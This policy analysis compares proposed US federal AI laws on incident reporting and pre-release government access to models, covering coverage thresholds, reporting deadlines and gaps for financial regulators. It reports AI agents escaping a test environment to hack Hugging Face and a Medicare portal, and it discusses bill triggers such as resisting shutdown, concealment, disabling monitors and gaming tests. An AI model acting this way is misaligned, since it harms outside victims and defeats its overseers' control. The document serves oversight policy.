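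On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would keep state laws that offer more protection and override weaker ones. A week later she had not released the text, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support the revision. The text will matter because a state law can be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. If the federal law required developers to report every theft of weights within seven days, and New York's required them to report only thefts that led to injury, but within three days, a court might have to decide which law protected people more.

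The midterm elections of November 2026 made it more likely that federal standards would be a floor, which states could exceed. Democrats won majorities in both houses, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, will join the House leadership in January. He has said he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling, and he is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that would set a floor. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will also enter the House in January.

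But Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need some Republican support even to send him legislation. The companies might help a bill pass. From January they will have to follow two more state laws, and they may accept a stricter federal duty than they would like in exchange for a single set of rules. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

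## Which companies and models should have to report?

Congress will have to decide which developers a federal reporting duty covers. Bills so far have relied on four measures: the computing power used to train a model, the cost of developing it, the company's revenue, and what the model can do. This choice can matter more than the list of reportable events, because a developer that isn't covered doesn't have to report anything, however dangerous its model is.

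### Computing power

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's October 2023 order used the same threshold. It also appears in S. 2938, a Senate bill that would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

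Computing power appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The developer has to book the chips and decide how long to run them, and officials can compare its estimate with the size of its data centre. Models trained with more computing power have also generally been more capable.

A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, performance that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 27 times fewer by December 2026. The paper's range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, implies a reduction of between about 7 and 190 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*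 (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the savings appear only in large training runs, so small developers may gain less.

A strong model can fall far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, rivalled leading American models on many tests, but DeepSeek's published figures imply that training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

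An old computing-power threshold would still cover the newest models, because the leading developers keep using more computing power, but it would miss companies that reproduce a dangerous ability a year or two later at a fraction of the cost. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention counting the large model's computing power.

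### Money

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) bases its threshold on the cost of computing rather than the number of operations. It applies to AI systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, as determined by Homeland Security. Using market prices prevents a company that owns its chips from claiming a lower internal cost. The high threshold also excludes most universities and start-ups, which would find compliance hardest to afford.

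As computing gets cheaper, this threshold exempts larger training runs. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations would then cost about $139 million, above the $100 million threshold. If the rent fell to $1, the same training would cost about $69 million and the Act would no longer apply. Cheaper chips and more efficient training both let more companies build a dangerous model for less than $100 million.

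The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three groups by revenue and AI spending. A *large* developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a *very large* developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. All three groups would have to report incidents. Large developers would also have to report on the risks of using their own models internally, and very large ones would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the Canary Institute's blog, estimates that roughly five companies would be very large.

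### Revenue

Revenue is easy to check because companies already record it for tax and investors. A revenue threshold also spares small businesses. The usual threshold for the heaviest duties has become $500 million in annual revenue. The three state laws use it, as did a Utah bill that failed after White House opposition (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act largely matched the states' definition of a large developer and added a revenue threshold for other frontier developers. The sponsors dropped the $500 million figure before introducing the bill in July, and the bill's basic reporting duties have no revenue test.

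They had good reason to drop the revenue test, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which investors had valued at $32 billion when its website contained about 320 words. If revenue were the only test, such a company might not have to report anything to the government.

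A revenue threshold also delays coverage of new developers. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A new developer could release its first model in February 2027, earn $3 billion from it by December, and remain outside the Act until January 2028.

### Capability

Two bills try to measure the danger directly. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). It defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. A new board at the Commerce Department's standards institute would design tests to determine which abilities qualify. Including economic security matters for banks because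 a model that could break into payment networks might qualify on that ground alone.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, leaves more for the Commerce Department to decide. The department would set "capability or other thresholds" and then designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety.

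A capability test can cover a small, cheap model that the other three measures miss. But a developer that has never tested whether its model can design a toxin may not know that it has to report. Results also depend on how hard the testers try and which version of the model they test.

Warner's phrase "could be modified" keeps a developer from avoiding the definition by training its model to refuse dangerous requests, since someone else could remove the refusals. But a broad reading could include many ordinary models, because enough extra training can teach a model almost anything. The board would have to decide how much modification to assume.

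### Five cases

The following cases are invented. Their computing costs assume the $2 chip above.

- **A large laboratory.** Larkmoor has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $400 million. Only its staff use the model. An older model, which also cost more than $100 million to train, earns Larkmoor $1 billion a year, and the company has spent $4 billion on AI development in three years.
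- **A small biology firm.** Twelve people have trained a model on genetic sequences with 5 × 10^23 operations, for about $700,000. It is unusually good at designing toxins, and the firm plans to sell access to it.
- **A security firm.** It downloads an openly released model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It spends just over $1 million teaching the model to attack software and removing its refusals, then earns $20 million a year from customers.
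- **A Norwegian developer.** It has trained a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and earns $800 million a year from it, partly from American users.
- **A regional bank.** It runs an unmodified copy of an open model on its own computers to screen payments.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Secure A.I. Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes | Unclear | If Commerce designates it | Only once it plans a release |
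| Small biology firm | No | No | If Commerce designates it | Probably |
| Security firm | Unclear | No | Probably, if Commerce has designated the original model | Probably |
| Norwegian developer | Yes | Yes | If Commerce designates it | Probably |
| Regional bank | No | No | No | No |

**Internal use.** The FRONTIER Act deals best with Larkmoor because it applies from the start of training, even if Larkmoor never releases the model. Warner's bill applies only when a company is about to put a model on the market. The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to interpret. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. However, a company that qualifies through one model might also have to report incidents involving its other expensive models. Larkmoor would then have to report incidents involving its new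 model because its older one qualifies, but a laboratory that had never released anything would still not be covered.

Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act may give more attention to internal models. It would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

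**Specialised models.** The biology firm falls outside the FRONTIER Act both because its model uses too little computing and because the model is not general-purpose. Biden's order would probably have covered the firm, because it set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Congress could restore that threshold without giving a regulator any new discretion.

**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download and change an open-weight model, so the original developer may never learn what the security firm has done with it. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training, which puts the altered model above 10^26 operations. But the Act covers companies that have "trained" a frontier model, and it is unclear whether adding half a percent to someone else's training qualifies. If it does, a shop that adapted the same model to answer customers' questions might have to report too.

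European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a modifier as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. That would exempt the shop, but also the security firm. Moran's bill instead bases coverage on the modification's effect, covering a company that substantially modifies a designated model if Commerce finds that the change makes the model meet a threshold. This wording may miss someone who makes a harmless model dangerous, because the original model would not have been designated.

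**Foreign developers.** The FRONTIER Act extends to companies in "foreign commerce", and the AI Kill Switch Act does not limit its revenue test to American sales. But the Norwegian developer could close its paid service and post the weights online for free. The AI Kill Switch Act would then probably no longer cover it, because that Act applies only to companies with both revenue and a hosted service or something similar. The FRONTIER Act would still apply, although a company with no American office could be hard to punish. An American cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting the model could fall under the AI Kill Switch Act even if it had never trained a model.

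**Users.** No bill would cover a bank that uses a frontier model, even though the model's developer cannot see what happens on the bank's computers. Requiring every user to report to the Commerce Department would produce many trivial reports. Bank supervisors are better placed to collect this information because they already examine the bank's systems and require it to report serious computer failures to them.

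### Fixed numbers or a regulator's judgement?

With a fixed numerical threshold, a developer knows whether it will have to report before it spends $100 million, and officials cannot extend the duty to a company because they dislike it. The FRONTIER Act goes further by allowing the Commerce Department to raise the thresholds but never lower them. Its sponsors probably wanted to reassure smaller companies that a later administration would not make them report.

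Raising the computing threshold could make sense if cheap chips let many harmless models pass 10^26. But the Act also tells Commerce to consider more efficient training, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the thresholds as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk". Commerce could not keep them calibrated that way if the danger spread to models that use less computing, because it can only raise the computing threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes the reverse, a power only to lower it. Allowing changes in both directions would be better, since nobody knows whether harmless large models or dangerous small ones will become the bigger problem.

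Moran's bill relies almost entirely on the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write the rules. Until it did, no developer would have to report. The department's record is discouraging, since it never finished its rules under Biden's order. The bill also requires Commerce to consult developers, which would help the department understand the technology but also let developers argue for thresholds just above their own models.

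As a compromise, the AI Kill Switch Act starts with numerical definitions and tells Homeland Security to update them every year. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but it lets the developer argue otherwise and allows the European Commission to designate models below that level.

A federal duty could likewise start with a threshold of 10^26 operations and let Commerce designate specific models below it when there is evidence of a dangerous capability. The large laboratories would have to report from the start, even if Commerce were short of staff. The biology firm would be less certain whether it would have to report, but Commerce would first have to show why its model was dangerous. Some dangerous small models would still go unreported because no one had discovered the danger.

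### A different boundary for financial reports

None of these tests would identify the companies that should file exposure reports. In the earlier example of Larkmoor's data centre, regulators who received reports only from developers would see Larkmoor's guarantee but not the bank's loan to the private credit fund, through which the losses could spread to other borrowers.

Landlords matter for a similar reason. A property company that has never trained a model could still default if it rented three data centres to the same developer and that developer left. Even among the seven technology companies in the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion total, Oracle and Broadcom are included mainly because of their cloud and chip businesses.

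The spending test in the FRONTIER Act would not help, because it counts only costs that a company has already paid or incurred for AI development. It would miss a lease that begins in 2028, which commits the company to future spending, and a bank's loan to a data-centre owner, which is not spending on AI development.

Whether a firm must file exposure reports should therefore depend on how much it could lose or might have to pay. Applying the threshold to each firm's total AI exposure would prevent firms from avoiding reports by spreading their money across many loans or investments. If regulators asked only about individual holdings above $100 million, an insurer could hold $90 million of debt in each of 20 data centres, $1.8 billion in all, and report nothing. Calculating the total would require a common definition of an AI exposure, since repayment of a loan to a utility may depend heavily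 on one data centre or hardly at all.

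## What would count as a reportable incident, and how fast must it be reported?

An incident-reporting law must specify seven things: which events trigger a report, how much the developer must know before the reporting period begins, how long that period lasts, what the report must contain, who receives it, what later updates are required, and who else may see the report. A short deadline achieves little if the law's definition of an incident excludes what happened, or if the report goes to an office that cannot warn the people in danger.

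Three House bills would require incident reporting: the FRONTIER Act, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Ted Lieu.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering events | Access to model weights without permission, loss of control, deception of the developer, catastrophic harm | Evasion of human control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, near misses | Resistance to shutdown, concealment, loss of control, serious harm, all outside testing |
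| Clock starts when the developer | Learns enough facts for a reasonable belief | Knows or reasonably believes | Becomes aware |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 7 days, or less if the danger is imminent or continuing | 15 days |
| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use | What happened, when the developer found out, suspected causes, implications for security and safety | Not specified |
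| Recipient | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security, through its cyber agency |
| Updates | Allowed | Required | Not mentioned |
| Onward sharing | State attorneys general who opt in | Congressional leaders, and other agencies if Commerce chooses | Congress, after an emergency order |

None of the three bills appears to have changed since its introduction. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the original text of the FRONTIER Act, and in July LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed no amendments to Moran's bill. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan's unpublished revision of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise.

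The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have shortened its reporting deadline once. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that their June draft allowed 15 days. A developer would have only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that report would go to a law enforcement agency.

Like the duty in Moran's bill, the reporting duties in the other two bills would start some time after the president signed the bills. Commerce would have 180 days to set up the FRONTIER Act's reporting channel, and Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rule requiring reports under the Kill Switch Act.

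### When does a company know?

The FRONTIER Act uses a test similar to New York's and Illinois's, so the 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if its managers have not drawn a conclusion. Moran's bill depends more on what the company actually believed. The Kill Switch Act, like California's law, leaves the most room for delay because the company has to be aware of the incident itself before the clock starts.

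Suppose an alert on 1 March shows that one of Larkmoor's agents, working for a customer, has used a password that nobody gave it. On 3 March an engineer reads the log and finds that the agent has entered a supplier's network. On 12 March an internal review concludes that Larkmoor had lost control of the agent.

The FRONTIER Act would probably require a report by 6 March, three days after the engineer read the log. Under Moran's bill, the deadline would be 10 March if the engineer's belief counts as the company's, and 19 March if only the review's conclusion counts. Under the Kill Switch Act, the corresponding deadlines would be 18 and 27 March. Larkmoor could postpone the 19 and 27 March deadlines by taking longer over its review.

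A deadline doesn't help if nobody at the company has noticed the incident, as happened with the Medicare breach. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting others report. Outside assessors of the largest developers would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. If that includes companies, Hugging Face could have reported the attack on its systems by 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but not those from the public. Victims sometimes learn of an incident before the developer does, so the Act should require someone to read their reports too.

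### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face breach?

If the clock had started on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, the deadlines would have been:

- 23 July under the FRONTIER Act
- 27 July under Moran's bill
- 4 August under the Kill Switch Act.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before all three deadlines, so the deadlines would not have made it disclose sooner. A confidential report might still have given officials technical details that OpenAI kept out of its announcement.

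An earlier trigger could have made a much bigger difference. OpenAI staff had noticed by 26 May that the models had access to the open internet. If that access had been a reportable incident, the deadlines would have been about 29 May, 2 June and 10 June, the last of them a month before the attack began on 11 July.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the July attack if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The damage was far too small to count as catastrophic, but the Act also covers "loss of control", even if it causes no harm. OpenAI's agents left an environment that the company expected to contain them and attacked a real business, which fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The Act excludes some behaviour in tests, but only for incidents in which a model deceives its developer.

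However, the Act does not define loss of control. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control of the agents because it could switch them off at any time. The argument would have been stronger in May, when the models had reached the internet but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. Congress could settle this by defining loss of control as a model acting on outside systems without permission, whether or not the developer could have stopped it.

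Moran's bill would have covered the breach most clearly, if Commerce had designated the model. One of its triggers is a model trying to evade oversight, get round safeguards or gain access to systems without permission. The bill excludes such behaviour only if three conditions hold:

1. The behaviour arose solely from a test designed to produce it.
2. The model was not in production use.
3. The behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly in use.

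OpenAI could have made a case for the first two, because the test encouraged hacking, though presumably not of outside companies, and OpenAI had not released the model. The third would have become harder to defend in August, when OpenAI discovered that another agent had broken into the Medicare portal while doing ordinary research.

The exclusion might not have mattered, because Moran's bill also requires developers to report capabilities that could significantly help attacks on important software or critical infrastructure, with no exception for tests. The model demonstrated such a capability by breaking into Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have had to report it weeks earlier if its test results had already shown that capability.

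The Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would probably not have covered the breach. It covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", in a statement that Broadband Breakfast quotes from Roll Call.

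The exclusion covers red-teaming, which the bill defines as structured testing in a controlled environment, and "other structured testing", which it does not define. Homeland Security could reply that Hugging Face's live systems were not part of a controlled environment, but that would only rule out red-teaming. Since red-teaming already covers structured tests in a controlled environment, "other structured testing" may well include tests with weaker controls. It would be safer to exclude only events that stay inside the test environment.

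A second obstacle is that the Act may not cover unreleased models. This would be less of a problem if OpenAI was already selling one of the two models that escaped, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) mentions.

In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The bill would probably require a report of an attack on an outside company. It is less certain that it would have required one about the warning signs in May.

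### Harm, loss of control, capability and luck

The bills differ most in how far a danger has to develop before a company must report it. The following examples assume that each law covers the developer and its model.

| Event | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy copies the weights but has not used them | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief tries to copy the weights and fails | Only if the thief gained access to them | Yes, if the attempt could credibly have succeeded | No |
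| An agent working for a customer exceeds its permissions but does no damage | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| A test shows that a model can break into banks | No | Probably | No |
| A criminal uses a model to break into one bank | Only if the harm is catastrophic | Probably, as evidence of a dangerous capability | Only if the damage is very large |
| Luck alone prevents a serious incident | No | Yes | No |

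A rule that requires reports only after harm has occurred is the easiest to apply. Investigators can count deaths and estimate damage, and the agency will receive few reports about events that didn't matter. But the reports come too late to prevent the first disaster. Unlike the three state laws, the FRONTIER Act requires a report of stolen weights even if no one has been killed or injured, so officials could start looking for the thief before the model is used.

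The Kill Switch Act does not mention outsiders stealing weights. The omission fits the Act's purpose, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computers. But Homeland Security would still want to know that the copy existed.

Requiring companies to report loss of control can give the government a warning before anyone is hurt. The Kill Switch Act describes loss of control in more detail than the FRONTIER Act does. It covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions, disabling a monitor or gaining access to its own weights. A company could still dispute whether the goal was unintended, especially if it had given the system a vague instruction such as "find the data".

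A capability trigger gives the earliest warning. If Larkmoor's model broke into the copy of a regional bank's network, Moran's bill would probably require a report within seven days, even if nobody outside the company had used the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same result would not be an incident. It might appear in the quarterly summary of internal risks that large developers would send Commerce, but that would be too late for a bank that needs to repair its software that week.

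A deadline measured in days is hard to apply to capabilities, because they often develop gradually. Suppose Larkmoor's model succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts in January, 6 of 20 in February and 15 of 20 in March. Moran's bill applies to capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate" attacks, and Larkmoor could argue that its model first met that standard in any of the three months. A cautious company would report in January and a less cautious one in March, so the cautious one would look more dangerous. Commerce could prevent this by specifying a test and a threshold score.

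Moran's bill also covers AI that can significantly speed up AI research, but only if the model has shown this ability "when unprompted" and the developer knows or reasonably believes that the result could have serious implications for national security or public safety. If staff asked a model to do research and it did a year's work in a month, that might not count. Because staff normally ask, the "unprompted" condition could exclude most of the evidence that officials want.

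Only Moran's bill requires reports of near misses. A developer would have to report a serious incident that was reasonably likely to happen but was prevented only by something other than the developer's own safeguards, such as a third party's actions or luck. Suppose Larkmoor leaves its weights on an unprotected server for a week and nobody finds them. Larkmoor might have to report a near miss even though nobody stole the weights or tried to, because only luck kept them safe. If its routine security scan had closed the server within an hour, Larkmoor would not have to report anything.

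This is a sensible way to limit the number of reports, because safeguards stop problems every day. But it gives companies an incentive to credit their own safeguards. Larkmoor might say that a guard noticed the exposed server because the company trains its staff well, when in fact he had opened the wrong folder. Officials would also not learn about safeguards that nearly failed.

### How to avoid a flood of reports

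Moran describes his bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. To work as one, it has to cover events that look minor at first. But the bill's trigger for evasive behaviour has no minimum level of seriousness, so any attempt to get round a safeguard could count. Its triggers for cyber and weapons capabilities apply only when the risk could be serious.

Suppose a developer's models complete a billion tasks a month, and in one task per million a model tries to get round a restriction. The developer would have to report 1,000 events a month. Most might be as trivial as an agent trying a blocked website twice. The Commerce Department's small testing centre could miss the one report about an agent that had found a way into a power company. A developer that wanted to hide a serious event could also report it truthfully and rely on nobody noticing it among the rest.

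Moran's bill directs Commerce to limit unnecessary duplication and burden, so Commerce could probably solve much of this problem through its rules. It could require an individual report whenever a model acts on systems outside the developer's control or disables the developer's monitoring. A monthly count by type would be enough for the remaining attempts. If attempts rose from one to ten per million tasks after a new model arrived, officials could ask why without reading thousands of separate reports.

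A short first notice would ease the conflict between speed and accuracy, because officials don't need a full account of an incident to start warning other companies. OpenAI published its fuller account of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, 37 days after it identified its agents. No company could produce such an account in 72 hours, and trying might take engineers away from containing the incident.

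The first notice could answer five questions:

- What happened, as far as the company knows?
- Is it still happening?
- Which outside systems or products are affected?
- Who needs a warning now?
- Whom can officials call at any hour?

A full report could follow within 30 days, covering the cause, the safeguards that failed and the repairs. Under a 72-hour deadline starting on 20 July, the first notice of the Hugging Face breach would have been due on 23 July. If the 30 days started on the same date, the full report would have been due on 19 August, a week before OpenAI finished its account.

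Moran's bill comes closest to this arrangement. It requires developers to report only the details they know and to supplement the report as important information becomes available. Moran's office presents this as a way to encourage good-faith reporting. But the bill sets no deadline for the full account, so a company could send a thin first notice and claim for months that it had learned nothing important. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report but does not clearly require it to, and the Kill Switch Act does not mention updates.

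A long deadline for the first notice is harder to justify when the full report has a separate deadline. A company that knows its agent is inside another company's network can write a short notice reporting that in an afternoon, and can correct the notice the next day if it was wrong.

### Would the Treasury hear about a financial disruption?

Suppose the faulty update to Larkmoor's fraud-screening model delays payments at 60 banks. The FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, would probably not require an incident report. Moran's bill probably wouldn't either, since it covers serious risks to national security and public safety and does not mention financial stability. Commerce could add other kinds of incident by rule, but only if they relate to national security or public safety.

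The Kill Switch Act is the only one of the three that might cover a purely financial failure. Its definition includes unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least $100 million of "economic damages". Larkmoor would have to report if the delays cost each of the 60 banks $2 million, a total of $120 million, but not if they cost each bank $1.5 million, a total of $90 million.

Larkmoor would not know the total until the banks had calculated their losses and shared the figures, and the 15 days might not begin until then. The Act also does not define economic damages. A single morning's fall in bank shares could reach the threshold if such losses count, but Larkmoor might never reach it if only direct costs count. A trigger based on how many banks had stopped making payments, and for how many hours, would be quicker to apply.

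Some financial disasters would meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic harm. If a model acting without human oversight stole $2 billion from bank accounts, the theft would count as a loss of property. But the Act, like New York's law, excludes lost share value. The exclusion mentions only equity, so a lawyer could argue that a fall in bond values still counts if it resulted from a cyberattack or another event on the Act's list. A trading agent that escaped its limits might also be reportable as a loss of control, regardless of how its trades affected prices.

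None of the three would likely cover funds that sold together because they used the same model. In the earlier example of ten funds, each fund's model acted as its owner intended, and the damage came from all ten selling at once. No single developer or fund could be expected to recognise this as an incident on the day, so market regulators would have to look for it in trading data.

The Treasury might not see a report even if it concerned banks. The incident provisions of all three bills leave out the Treasury and FSOC, the council of financial regulators. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, so New York's attorney general could have a right to read about a threat to a payment network when the Treasury Secretary did not. The Act also limits access to people with a specific need to know, who might include a Treasury official.

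Moran's bill allows but does not require Commerce to share reports with other agencies, such as the Treasury. Commerce must notify congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing danger, but those committees do not include House Financial Services or Senate Banking. For less urgent reports, the 30-day deadline for notifying the same people appears to apply only to supplements, so Congress might not hear about an ordinary first report until the developer supplemented it.

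Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the Treasury, before ordering a developer to restrict or shut down a system. The developer would then have to tell the system's users as far as practicable. A bank that used the model to screen payments might therefore learn of the order from the developer before the bank's regulator knew.

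If Larkmoor's agent escaped its limits and entered the payment program that 40 banks share, Larkmoor would have 72 hours to tell Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's 24-hour deadline applies only when life or health is at risk. In the earlier example, the attacker took one day to freeze 12 of the banks. Moran's bill suits this case better because it requires faster reporting of any imminent risk of "serious harm", which could include financial harm. Commerce would still have to choose the deadline.

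Congress could close most of this gap with two short additions to any of the bills. One would require a report when an AI failure stops several financial firms from making payments. The other would require the agency that receives a report about banks, markets or payment systems to pass it to the Treasury within 24 hours. The Treasury could then warn the other members of FSOC, which supervise the firms at risk. For this to work, the first notice would have to name any financial firms the developer knows are using the model, which none of the three bills specifically requires.

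## Should the government be told before a model is released?

A pre-release report gives the government time to prepare before criminals and foreign spies can use a model. It helps most with hacking, because a software company can often repair a flaw within days of hearing about it. It helps less with biological weapons, because a vaccine takes longer than three weeks to develop, but officials could still check whether the model's safeguards work.

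Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer, plans to release a model on 1 August and gives a federal agency access on 11 July. On 14 July the agency finds that the model can break into a payment program that 40 banks share. The program's supplier and the banks need 16 days to write, test and install a repair, so they finish on 30 July, two days before the release. If the agency had first seen the model on 1 August and taken the same three days, attackers could have used the model against the banks until 20 August.

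Early access to models helps fix flaws only if the agency tells the supplier about them. A June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would find flaws and coordinate repairs. In August the government narrowed the programme, known as Gold Eagle, to sorting reports and removing duplicates before the reports enter an existing system, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Early access to more models may therefore uncover flaws faster than anyone can organise the repairs.

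### The voluntary arrangement of June 2026

President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. He had rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, and the final version was less ambitious, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes an arrangement with three steps:

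1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

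The 30 days end when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before its public release. If Larkmoor gave its model to selected banks on 1 July and to everyone else on 1 August, the government could have had access from 1 June.

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not have imposed such a requirement anyway unless an existing statute supported it or Congress passed a new one.

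Outsiders know little about how the arrangement works in practice. The agencies had until 1 August to design it, and the administration reportedly finished in early August but kept the result private, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the range of models it covered was unclear.

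The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train its model to do badly on tests it had seen. But the government could still publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can challenge it, since none of this would reveal the test questions.

### Three bills that would make access compulsory

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act and the American AI Security Act would both give the NSA access to models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would instead have the Energy Department test models.

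| | June 2026 order | Warner | Gottheimer–Lawler | Hawley–Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Federal agencies | NSA | NSA | Energy Department |
| What the developer provides | Access, if it chooses | The model, its weights and the software to run it | Access, and information on training, safety tests and release plans | Code, training data and weights, on request |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | At least 21 days before release | 30 days, extendable by 30 | No fixed period |
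| What must happen before release | Nothing | Access and registration | The developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations | The developer has to comply with the testing programme |

Warner's bill is the closest of the three to a reporting duty. Once Larkmoor had given the NSA access, waited 21 days and entered the model in a public register, it could release the model even if the NSA had found something alarming. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime and points out that the bill has no process for settling disagreements about test results.

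One clause in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) comes closer to licensing. A developer that skipped the access step would face a daily fine for as long as its model was available without the NSA's security guidance. The bill calls this guidance voluntary and sets no deadline for the NSA to issue it. To avoid prosecution, the developer would have to withdraw the model and give the NSA access within seven days of a warning. For a developer that had missed the first deadline for giving access, the guidance could in effect become a condition of staying on the market. Congress could avoid this by stopping the fine once the developer had given access and waited 21 days.

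The bill's most useful provision for banks would require the NSA to let operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that write their software, test a frontier model in a secure environment before its release. The payment program's supplier could then use the model to look for flaws in its own product instead of waiting for the NSA to find them. Other federal agencies could also use the environment if they paid their share of the cost, which might have let the Federal Reserve test Mythos in the months when it had no access. The Treasury Secretary would also appoint at least one member of the board that decides which abilities make a model dangerous enough for the bill to cover.

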